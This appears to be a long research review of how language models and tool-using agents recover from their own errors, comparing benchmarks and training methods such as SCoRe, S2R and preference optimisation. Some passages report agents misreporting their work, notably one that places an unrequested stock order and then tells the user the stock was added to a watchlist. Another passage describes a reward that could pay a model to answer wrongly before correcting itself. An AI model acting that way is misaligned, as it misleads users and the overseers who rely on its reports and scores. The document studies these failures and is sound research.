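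The theorem also depends on SFT examples that contain no mistakes. When Wei and Kim instead trained the pretrained model on the RLVR model's own walks, it learned to backtrack as efficiently as the RLVR model. This agrees with Tsui's finding that training on a few thousand reasoning traces greatly reduced a chat model's blind spot. The length penalty also matters, because every walk in the maze continues until it finds the target. The reward for success is therefore always 1, and only the penalty distinguishes a good walk from a bad one. Wei and Kim expect a limit on length to have the same effect.

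The theorem does not cover preference fine-tuning. By the same reasoning, though, training on pairs of flawless and failed answers would teach a model as little about getting out of dead ends as SFT does. Pairs that compare ways of continuing after an error could teach that skill.

### How often second thoughts change the answer

Kang and colleagues found that eight reasoning models left the answer unchanged in more than 90% of re-examinations. The models generated 17% to 48% of their tokens after first stating an answer, and these tokens added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models also re-examined their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking should have been more useful.

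*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports even less benefit for DeepSeek-R1. Checking after the first answer corrected only five failed answers, and in all five the model changed the format but not the reasoning. Most of the checking repeated earlier steps. In many answers, the model also started again without identifying why its previous attempt had failed.

These figures make self-checking look nearly useless partly because most first answers are already right and need no correction. For recovery, the relevant figure is the share of wrong first answers that a model repairs. Another experiment by Kang and colleagues allows a rough estimate. They trained a small model to detect when Qwen3-8B had stated an answer, then stopped its reasoning there:

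| Problems | Accuracy when stopped at the first answer | Accuracy when left to continue | Net share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

The last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of answers that were wrong when the model was stopped. On MATH-500, letting the model continue removed 3.0 of the 5.6 percentage points of error. The detector probably sometimes stopped the model before it had settled on an answer, so the estimates may be too high. Still, a model can correct a substantial share of its wrong first answers even when nearly all of its rechecks only confirm what it wrote.

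A useful self-check must also identify the right step to return to. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) builds a theory around this requirement and tests it on arithmetic and equation solving with one injected error. When asked for the earliest wrong step, Qwen3-4B-Instruct identified the exact step in a fair share of cases and occasionally chose a much later one. But the researchers prompted the model to look for an error, which models often fail to do on their own.

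### *The Illusion of Insight*

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the most critical study of mid-answer changes. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks with checkable answers. They trained the smallest model on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and the larger two only on mathematics. They collected more than a million answers at regular points during training. GPT-4o labeled the answers in which the model switched strategies, and its labels agreed well with human ones.

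Such shifts occurred in 6.31% of answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 2.57% in answers with a shift and 16.44% in the rest. This large difference is misleading. More than 80% of the model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. The separate results are more informative:

| Model and task | Answers with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
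|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

In mathematics, answers with a shift in strategy were clearly less accurate, partly because models change strategy more often on hard questions. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared answers to the same question, the smallest model's accuracy gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. In crosswords, answers with a shift were more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant in the same-question comparison.

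Even on a single question, a model is more likely to change strategy when its current attempt is going badly, and such attempts would often fail anyway. The remaining deficit therefore shows that visible changes of strategy in mathematics are associated with more wrong answers, but not that the model would have done better without them.

The researchers also found no increase in shifts during training. But the runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and improved accuracy in mathematics by only 4 to 8 points, whereas R1-Zero hardly used "wait" before step 4,000. They also found few shifts when they tested the finished DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, but the results for R1 are hard to trust. The paper gives R1's shift rate as 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another. It also reports that R1's answers without a shift were only about 54% accurate on MATH-500, where Kang and colleagues say leading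 models exceed 95%.

Prompting the models to reconsider worked better than waiting for them to do so on their own. After the smallest model answered, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried it again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Its accuracy rose by 8.41 points in mathematics, from 32.2% to 40.6%, but by only 0.45 points on crosswords and almost nothing on Rush Hour.

The gain was larger when the model had been uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens instead of concentrating it on one. They averaged entropy over each answer and compared the most uncertain 20% of answers with the rest. Shifts the model made unprompted did not become reliably helpful, even at high entropy.

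In mathematics, the cue turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Sampling again without the cue would produce about as many changes in each direction, so the net gain is real. However, the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and also changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. It gained overall because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, the accuracy of a model that started at 66% would fall to about 59%. A cue to reconsider is therefore safest when there is reason to suspect a mistake, such as high entropy.

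### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A model can also recover from an error without visibly reconsidering it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) placed an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They then checked separately whether the reasoning reached the right result and whether the final answer the model wrote after its reasoning was right.

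Three of the four models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They had 8 to 32 billion parameters and learned from R1's outputs without going through RLVR themselves. On school mathematics, their reasoning ended wrong but their final answer was right in 55–78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. In one example, the largest model's reasoning ended at $20, but its final answer was the correct $18.

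The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error in its reasoning in 42.7% of cases on school mathematics and 81.9% on harder problems. It recovered silently in another 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively. How openly a reasoning model recovers evidently depends on its training, but this comparison can't isolate the cause because the models also differ in size and base model.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error internally. The models might instead have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again in the final answer, or remembered the answer from their training data. The pattern persisted on newly written problems, so memory is an unlikely explanation. The pattern also persisted when the researchers hid the question from the model, and when they made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". These tests make it less likely that the model solved the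 problem again from scratch, but reasoning usually repeats the numbers in the question, so the model could still have used them to redo the calculation.

Steering provides better evidence. The researchers computed a direction from the difference between silently recovered and ordinary answers, and added it while Qwen3-4B was running. Accuracy on school mathematics after injected errors rose from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting the direction lowered it to just over 50%. Steering made little difference on ordinary problems. The direction therefore influences recovery, however the model normally uses it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, "Wait" was among the words the direction most favored.

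Silent recovery almost disappeared when the researchers injected no error. Wrong reasoning led to a right final answer in at most 1.9% of all answers. On school mathematics, this was 5–11% of the answers with wrong reasoning, still far below the rates after injected errors. Some of this difference is expected, because the injected errors were simple and fell mostly on problems the models could solve, whereas a model's own error was counted only if it was still uncorrected at the end of the reasoning. A model that recovers from most injected errors may therefore still leave most of its own remaining errors uncorrected.

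Silent recoveries raise V as much as open ones, but a person reading the reasoning would see a wrong result followed by an unexplained right one. Phan and colleagues do not establish whether the ability comes from text prediction or from later training.

### When starting again works better

Backtracking uses computation that a model could instead use to make several fresh attempts. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared the two approaches by training small models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku. One model imitated the record of a search algorithm, including its dead ends. The other imitated only the correct solutions and made many independent attempts at test time, succeeding if any attempt was right. With equal computation, independent attempts did better on Countdown and backtracking did better on Sudoku.

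On Countdown, the backtracking model had learned the algorithm's flaws. The algorithm solved only 57% of the training puzzles, and the model tended to make many mistakes on the puzzles where the algorithm made many. Making the model larger did not help, because its performance was already close to the limit set by its training examples. The model trained on correct solutions could find shorter routes to an answer, and it solved most of its puzzles in fewer than 10 attempts.

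The model also learned from the records to write out steps that it could have done internally. When Qin and colleagues removed one step of each search from the examples, the backtracking model did about as well as the model that made independent attempts. Long answers also take a lot of compute, because the amount needed to process the earlier text grows with the square of the length.

Sudoku favors backtracking because its solutions are much longer. The puzzles had about 20 of 81 cells filled in, so a fresh attempt has to get about 60 cells right. If a model chose each cell correctly 95% of the time, it would complete all 60 without an error in about 5% of attempts. A model that can undo a wrong cell keeps the rest of its work. The search algorithm also provided better training examples here, since it solved 98% of the puzzles.

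Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO, using only puzzles the models had already seen, and this changed the result. The backtracking model improved at every level of computation and solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles at the longest length, more than the algorithm it had imitated. It also moved away from the algorithm's search order. Reinforcement learning made the backtracking it had learned by imitation more efficient, much as in Wei and Kim's maze.

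The other model's first attempts improved greatly, to about 42% correct. The puzzles it now solved on the first attempt were mostly ones it could already solve within 64 attempts. But its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped much less than before. RLVR can therefore narrow a model's range of answers, as preference training can. A model that never learned to backtrack then loses its other way of getting past a mistake, which is making a different attempt.

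The comparison also favored independent attempts. Anyone can check a Countdown or Sudoku solution instantly, so Qin and colleagues could count a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. When a question has no such check, a user with 64 different answers still has to decide which to believe.

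## Recovery by agents whose mistakes change files, accounts and settings

An agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools, often can't start again after a mistake the way a puzzle solver can. It may have deleted a file, paid a bill twice or changed a setting on someone's phone, and the change remains whatever the model writes next. Tests show that agents rarely repair such mistakes unaided, but these tests use models that have finished training, so they provide little evidence about which stage of training is responsible.

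### When the mistake is outside the text

In the arithmetic example, writing "17 × 6 is 102" corrects the error and supplies the number for the next step. An agent that writes "I enabled roaming on the wrong line" has detected its error but must still switch roaming off to correct it. The software can also make the error harder to notice. It reports whether it carried out a command, so enabling roaming on the wrong line returns a success message, which stays in the prefix as apparent evidence that the action was correct.

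An agent's recoverability, V, depends on the state of its environment as well as on the text. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, point out that a hidden configuration file can change while the screen looks the same. Two agents with identical screens could therefore have very different chances of success.

After some errors, V is zero for every model. In one case from *SecondChance*, a user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist, but the agent had no watchlist function at that point. It placed an order for one share instead, then told the user the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system lets an agent cancel an order but not delete it, and the benchmark counts the error as repaired only if the order book returns to its original state. This standard is strict, since many users would be satisfied with a cancelled order.

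The researchers traced 30 runs from the same environment state by state. In nine, repair became impossible at the moment of the wrong action. In 14, it was still possible at the end of the run, and the other seven were unclear. In the first nine cases, an agent would have to check before acting, because it couldn't restore the original state afterwards, however good it was at noticing mistakes.

### Whether agents go back by themselves

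Bang and colleagues tested five computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. They built each test from a task that the agent had already completed. They replayed the agent's recorded actions three times and kept the run only if it succeeded every time. Next, they stopped the replay partway through and saved that point as the target. They then prompted the same model to drift off course, usually by one action, or by five in a harder version. If the task's own checker reported a failure, the agent had to continue from there, with a limit of one, three or ten actions.

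Bang and colleagues counted an agent as recovered only if it returned to the target state. The screen had to match the target almost exactly, and replaying the rest of the original run from where the agent ended up had to complete the task. The replay catches hidden damage that a screenshot would miss.

Without further instructions, the agents seldom restored the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the test, did so in under 1% of cases on average, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had limited success. When Bang and colleagues told the agents to restore that state and showed them what it looked like, the success rate rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the agents have an ability to recover that they don't normally use.

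The figure for EvoCUA-32B probably understates how often it can repair a mistake. An agent that has opened the wrong menu may open the right one and carry on. The test would normally count this as a failure, because the remaining clicks of the original run no longer match what is on the screen. The result shows only that agents rarely recover by retracing their steps.

The gain of 17.86 points is also hard to interpret. The agents learned from the instruction that something was wrong, that they should go back, and what to go back to. Any of these could have produced the improvement. The models had also made the mistakes on request, and such mistakes may be easier or harder to repair than ordinary ones.

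Returning to an earlier state can help an agent complete a task, if the return succeeds. Bang and colleagues took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and restored an earlier state of each task for the model. Continuing from that state succeeded more often than restarting the task, even when they chose the state at random. The advantage was largest on the first attempt and shrank as the number of attempts rose to five.

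The benefit was much less certain when agents had to restore the state themselves:

| Agent | Task success without recovery attempts | With recovery attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

Each figure is an average of only two runs, with a spread of up to 4.4 points, so these changes could be noise. But a failed recovery may plausibly leave an agent worse off, because the agent may assume the recovery worked. In one case, a terminal window covered the document after a failed attempt, yet the agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the font list were still open.

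### Whether training on successful runs is to blame

Telling agents to recover helped least in the open models trained extensively for computer use. Bang and colleagues suggest that heavy post-training on runs that go straight from start to finish may have weakened these models' ability to recover. This would resemble Wei and Kim's result in a maze, where imitating perfect routes made it practically impossible to get out of a dead end.

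The comparison can't isolate the effect of specialized training, because it doesn't include the models the specialized agents were built from. EvoCUA-32B was built from Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a reasoning model, but Bang and colleagues compared it with Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B, which differ from it in much more than specialized training. Each agent also had its own set of test cases, drawn from the tasks it could solve. On the Linux benchmark, presentation software accounted for 38% of EvoCUA-32B's cases and 22% of Qwen3.5-9B's.

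Not all of EvoCUA's training favored recovery, either. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. The first was SFT on about 1,000 example runs. The second trained the agent on successful runs, ignoring steps that a judge model identified as redundant. That fits the description by Bang and colleagues, and it may have removed many of the detours from which the agent had recovered.

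The third stage was preference fine-tuning, using DPO on single steps. Xue and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones to find the step where the agent went wrong, then built two kinds of preference pairs. The first kind pairs the right action at that step (preferred) with the wrong one (rejected). The second kind starts just after the mistake. In the rejected continuation, the agent carries on as if nothing had gone wrong. In the preferred one, it stops, describes the unexpected screen and plans a remedy. As in the earlier DPO example, both continuations follow the error, so the pair directly trains the model to respond to it.

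*UI-TARS* (2025), the report that Bang and colleagues cite for the other specialized agent, describes similar training. The agent's developers used SFT on the corrected steps but not the erroneous ones, then used DPO to make corrected actions more likely than erroneous ones. The developers of both lines of agents therefore used preference fine-tuning to improve how the agents handled errors.

It is therefore surprising that EvoCUA-32B went back so rarely. The DPO pairs may have taught it to fix mistakes without going back, and the test mostly doesn't count such fixes. Training on cleaned-up successful runs may also have had more influence than the pairs. Or the agent may reason less than its starting model. On general benchmarks, its average output fell from 3,620 tokens to 2,514, which Xue and colleagues link to general training data without long reasoning.

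The EvoCUA paper's results don't settle the matter. The DPO stage raised success on the Linux benchmark by 3.21 points, but the paper doesn't report the effect of the recovery pairs alone or measure how often the agent recovered. Giving the same faulty states to Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and to EvoCUA after each training stage would distinguish between these explanations. The test should also give credit for repairs that continue from the faulty state instead of undoing the mistake.

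### Errors that agents made without prompting

The errors in *SecondChance* are more natural. Ten open-weight models attempted 487 tasks, and the researchers looked for changes to accounts, records or settings that differed from what the task required. They selected 129 errors and saved the history and the state of the environment right after each one. Thirty-eight of the errors came from customer service conversations in telecoms and banking, 37 from series of scripted requests, and 54 from tasks in simulated personal apps.

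Twelve models then continued from the saved points four times each, with a different level of help each time: none, a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of the mistake, and a repair plan. Two of the models, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini, had no runs in the personal apps. There were 5,760 runs in total.

At one saved point, a customer service agent has just enabled roaming on the wrong phone line, and the tool has reported success. The model that takes over sees the conversation so far and can use the same tools, while another model plays the customer. The notice adds one sentence saying that an earlier action was a mistake. The location identifies the mistake as the roaming command in message 50. The plan also explains what the command changed, how to undo it and when to involve the customer.

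To recover, the model must switch roaming off on that line, tell the customer about the mistake, leave other protected settings alone, follow the company's policy and finish the customer's original request. It must not claim to have done anything it hasn't. When given the location, GPT-6.1-sol fixed and reported the error in 14 model calls. When given the plan, it asked the customer first and needed 18 calls.

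The benchmark accepts a recovery whether the model explains the error before or after fixing it. In a supporting study with repeated runs, GPT-6.1-sol made 32 complete recoveries in customer service tasks when it knew where the error was. Only two would have counted if the rules had required it to explain the error and get the customer's agreement before fixing it.

Few runs met even the more lenient standard:

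| Help | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected / fully recovered | All 12 models: corrected / fully recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% / 16% | 1.9% / 1.5% |
| Notice | 21% / 15% | 2.3% / 1.9% |
| Location | 27% / 16% | 2.3% / 1.7% |
| Repair plan | 43% / 27% | 10.5% / 5.0% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best model by a wide margin. It made 12 of the 22 complete recoveries without help, although it accounted for only about 5% of the runs.

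These rates include errors that no agent could have repaired. Before testing the models, the researchers demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors and proved that 15 couldn't be fixed. They couldn't determine whether the other 57 were fixable. GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from 54% of the fixable errors in its two environments when it had a plan and 32% when it didn't. For 12 of the fixable errors, no model recovered at any level of help.

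An ordinary task score would have missed many of these failures. As noted earlier, 40 personal-app runs passed the task's own tests with the original error still in place. Some of them left a duplicate payment, which the tests evidently didn't check for.

Some models also made the situation worse. In the customer service tasks with a known fix, gpt-oss-20b never corrected the error, and in 26% of runs it made another change to the affected phone line or account, such as enabling roaming on the same line again or buying data for it. With a repair plan, it told the customer about the mistake in 61% of runs but didn't correct it in any of them.

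In most runs, a different model produced the earlier steps, including the wrong action, though they are presented to the agent as its own. The benchmark therefore doesn't directly measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes. A model might find those harder to spot because it would make the same misjudgment again.

The researchers turned reasoning off in the older Qwen3 models and GPT-5.4-mini, and set it to low in GPT-6.1-sol and the gpt-oss models. More reasoning might have raised the rates considerably, given how much it helped in tests of written errors. All 12 models had already been through post-training, so the benchmark can't show whether preference fine-tuning lowered their scores.

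### Which information helps an agent repair a mistake

Locating the mistake helped surprisingly little in *SecondChance*, where the wrong action remained in the history and its effects in the environment. It had helped in the test by Tyen and colleagues, but they removed the wrong step before the model continued.

A supporting experiment with 18 of the errors is closer to what Tyen and colleagues did. The researchers repaired the damage themselves, added the repair to the history, and let ten open-weight models continue. Task success was 44.4 percentage points higher than in runs without help, so the models could do much of the remaining work once the error was gone. But they undid the repair at least once in 20 of 180 runs, perhaps because the original wrong action was still in the history as an example to follow.

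Supplying the exact commands for the repair was less effective. Compared with the ordinary repair plan, it raised the share of corrected errors by 14.4 percentage points but the share of complete recoveries by only 3.3, an increase that could be due to chance. Many agents carried out the repair they were given but still failed to finish the task.

Knowing the current state may matter more than knowing that something went wrong. Mazaheri (2026), in *REPOT*, tested this on four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi. For each of 550 test cases, a correct plan ran about a third of the way, followed by one randomly chosen wrong action. A model with reasoning turned on then took over. These are the success rates for some of the methods:

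| What the model received | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| An error message | 20.7% | 3.1% |
| The verified current state | 83.1% | 40.4% |
| A rollback method | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| Verified information, and a restart from the beginning | 82.4% | 94.5% |

Verified state information helped far more than an error message. Mazaheri concludes that this information is the decisive signal for recovery. But the rollback method performed poorly even though the paper classes it with the methods that had such information, so how a model uses the information evidently matters too.

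Restarting did about as well as continuing for Gemini and much better for GPT-5.4-mini. An agent that has sent a payment can't restart, so the figures for the current state are more relevant to it. It can often check the current state, for example by reading back a phone line's settings after changing them. However, a puzzle has a known goal and simple rules, and software can describe its whole state exactly. An agent that reads an account's settings still has to work out what they should be.

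This may explain why the two agent benchmarks seem to disagree about unused ability. Bang and colleagues got a large improvement by telling agents to recover and showing them the target. In *SecondChance*, a notice barely helped, and most of the improvement came only when the agent also learned what had changed and how to reverse it. Both results fit an agent that can carry out many repairs but is poor at working out what needs repairing. A cue like "Wait" would help such an agent much less than it helps a chat model that has made a simple arithmetic mistake.

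### Mistakes that fill the history

An uncorrected error can also make later ones more likely, as in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues. The largest chat models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, so the length of the history can't explain the increase in errors.

The strength of this effect probably depends on the difficulty of each step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that only had to go up by 1 each time stayed accurate where the running total had failed. Errors can have this effect even if they don't resemble the model's own. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested ten models and reports that they became more likely to repeat failures as they saw more of them, even when the wrong answers were drawn at random.

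To see whether this affects real agents, Sinha and colleagues examined notes that other researchers had made on failed runs in three benchmarks. They looked for cases in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake or misjudged its progress because of what it had already written. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% in WebShop (online shopping tasks) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are rough, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it doesn't know what else to do, and the notes can't rule this out.

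In the running-total experiment, only Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't become less accurate as the errors increased. Writing out the steps didn't prevent this decline in Gemma 3 models.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the Qwen3 result. Reinforcement learning may have made the models focus on getting the task right instead of continuing the text in the same way. Or the models may have been working out each turn afresh, since the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history and the new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. In that case, the models avoided the old errors without correcting any. An agent that has made a wrong change to a customer's account would also need to correct that change.

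Asking the Gemma 3 models to check their previous total at every turn helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the history, and accuracy then collapsed. The same instruction made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Removing old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues let it see only the most recent part of the history. This method suits a running total because each step needs only the previous total. But an agent serving a customer may need a request from 40 messages earlier, and it can't repair a wrong change if the record of that change is gone. Teaching a model to disregard bad text can have a similar drawback. *Contextual Drag* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning a model to check a draft and start over if it is wrong may make the model less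 able to use a good draft.

Sinha and colleagues compared chat models with reasoning models but included no base models. Their suspicion that next-token prediction causes the problem therefore remains untested, as does the effect of preference fine-tuning on the problem. The running-total task would be a convenient test, because a base model can follow the format from a few examples and every checkpoint can continue the same history of errors.

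## Methods that train models to recover

Researchers have trained models to recover from mistakes in several ways, including preference training on data that contain mistakes. Most of these methods raise accuracy, but much of the measured gain comes from models making fewer mistakes or leaving correct answers unchanged, rather than recovering from mistakes.

### SCoRe and the failure of imitation

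Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model two attempts at each problem. After the first attempt, an instruction said that there might be an error and asked the model to correct it, if any. The wording was the same whether the answer was right or wrong. For mathematics they used Gemini 1.5 Flash. (They call the starting model the base model, meaning only that it had not yet had this training.)

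They first tried SFT on the model's own answers. One dataset kept only the cases in which the second attempt had fixed the first. Another joined wrong answers to right answers sampled separately. They also tried adding examples to each in which both attempts were right. SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method, did better than all of these:

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
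|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, with right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SFT on joined answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, with pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues found that imitation failed partly because the model learned to correct a fixed set of errors, while its own errors changed during training. Its correction rate rose on first attempts collected earlier but fell on the new ones it wrote itself. A coding experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro had similar results. SFT on joined answers was nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2 (59.8% against 60.6%). When the models revised their own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points with SFT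 and rose by 12.2 points with SCoRe.

The other reason is that the model learned to change little or nothing. In the extreme case, after SFT on joined answers and pairs of right answers, the second attempt never corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps up with the model's changing errors because it trains the model on answers it has just written. But it didn't stop the model from repeating its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved, but the difference between them did not grow. A model earns the same reward whether it corrects a bad first answer or writes a good one and copies it.

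SCoRe makes copying less attractive in two stages. In stage one, the model earns a reward for a right second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the starting model. It can't improve the first answer much, so it has to learn to improve the second. In stage two, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus:

bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, preferably above 1. With α = 2, the total reward for the two attempts is 3 if the model goes from wrong to right, 2 if both are right, 0 if both are wrong and −1 if it goes from right to wrong. A model could therefore get the most reward by learning to answer wrongly first and then correct itself. First attempts became more accurate during training, so this evidently didn't happen on a large scale.

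Stage one and the bonus both contributed. The full method got 64.4% of second attempts right, compared with 61.4% without stage one and 62.6% without the bonus. Reinforcement learning on single answers, which is close to ordinary RLVR, produced the most accurate first attempts (61.8%), but asking the model for a revision then lowered accuracy to 59.4%.

SCoRe turned an 11.2-point drop in accuracy between attempts into a 4.4-point gain. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The share of wrong first answers that the model fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%. This may understate the improvement, since the errors that remained after training were probably harder to fix. On coding problems, however, most of the gain came from fixing more wrong programs, with the share fixed rising from 17%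 to 32%.

Second attempts can also be a good use of computation. With a budget of 32 answers per problem, writing 16 answers and revising each one raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 points for taking the most common of 32 independent answers.

Kumar and colleagues always prompt the model to revise its answer in SCoRe, so their results don't show whether it would start a correction unprompted, which is what chat models most often fail to do. They also trained only one round of revision.

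### S2R: checking within one answer

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to check and correct themselves without a separate request. The model writes a solution, then a judgment of whether it is right. It tries again if the judgment is negative and stops if it is positive.

Ma and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each problem, they sampled five answers from the model and built examples with up to three of its failed attempts, each followed by a check identifying it as wrong, and then a correct solution. Examples for harder problems included more failed attempts. They computed the loss only on the checks and the final solution, so that the model would not learn to imitate the failed attempts. This stage used only 3,000 to 5,000 examples per model.

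Reinforcement learning then used about 10,000 problems. In one version, the whole answer earned +1 if its last solution was right and −1 otherwise. In another, every solution and every check earned its own reward. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems, using the version that rewards the last solution:

| Model | Before | SFT on ordinary solutions | SFT on reasoning traces | S2R, SFT only | S2R, with reinforcement learning |
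|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 35.6 | 42.1 | 58.4 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.3 | 30.8 | 42.0 | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 36.7 | 40.3 |

The reasoning traces came from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and the number of traces used to train each model matched its number of S2R examples. Reinforcement learning also raised the share of wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected and lowered the share of right answers that it changed to wrong ones.

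The large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weak evidence of better recovery. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 84.4%, but Qwen's own chat version of the same base model scored 83.2%. Liu and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt also greatly improve this base model's performance, so some of the gain could come from learning to answer in a suitable format. Llama gained almost nothing from the SFT stage and improved only after reinforcement learning.

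Ma and colleagues also compared two ways for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to check its answers. When the model solved the problem again, it rejected 57% of its wrong answers and accepted 91% of its right ones. When it judged the answer without solving the problem again, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones but accepted only 83% of the right ones. Solving a problem again in the same way often leads to the same mistake. S2R used the second kind of check for training, so it caught more errors but also rejected more right answers.

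### Preference training that rewards correction

SCoRe and S2R both reward right answers. Developers can also teach correction with preference pairs, the data used in the training stage that might suppress it. Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, do this with ordinary pairs of answers and no new labels. (Their abbreviation, SRPO, is the same as that of Kuaishou's unrelated method.)

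Unlike DPO, their method puts one answer, y, into the prompt and trains the model to write an improved one. For each pair, this part of the training minimizes

loss = ( p − ½ − β · [ log(π†(y′|q,y)/π_ref(y′|q,y)) − log(π†(y|q,y)/π_ref(y|q,y)) ] )²

where π† is the model when it acts as an improver, π_ref is the starting model, y′ is the other answer in the pair and p is the probability that raters prefer y′ to y. The loss is zero when the term in square brackets equals (p − ½)/β. If p = 0.9 and β = 0.1, that is 4, so the odds of writing y′ instead of repeating y become about 55 times as high as in the starting model. If raters prefer y, with p = 0.1, the target is −4 and the model learns to keep what it has. The same data therefore teach the model when to revise and when not to.

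As with the earlier shared-prefix pairs, the loss applies directly to what the model writes after a flawed text. A second part of the training trains the model to write first answers that the improver can hardly improve, which also encourages it to avoid mistakes.

Choi and colleagues trained a model on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. After five revisions, an AI judge preferred the model's summaries to human ones 90% of the time, and the method beat DPO by 15%. On a set of difficult chat prompts, its margin over DPO grew from 4% without revision to 6% after one revision. These gains are in general quality, which better wording can improve even when a summary contains no errors. As in SCoRe, the model also rewrites a finished answer instead of changing course partway through.

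In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) built preference data to teach models to stop partway through a harmful answer. They put the beginning of a harmful response into the prompt, marked it as the model's own text, and observed whether the model stopped or continued. The ten models they tested varied in how well they corrected course. For training, they used an automated pipeline to make 750,000 synthetic pairs in which the preferred response promptly turns away from the harmful content, then applied DPO to chat models with 7 billion parameters.

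*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, suggests that such data might be necessary because fine-tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Once a response is long enough, a safety-tuned model would continue it much as its base model does. If the same is true of reasoning errors, ordinary preference training would do little to help or harm recovery deep inside an answer, and only pairs that diverge late would change it. However, the suggestion is based on how models respond to attempts to get around their safety training, and it may not apply to wrong calculations.

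### Training on conversations that contain mistakes

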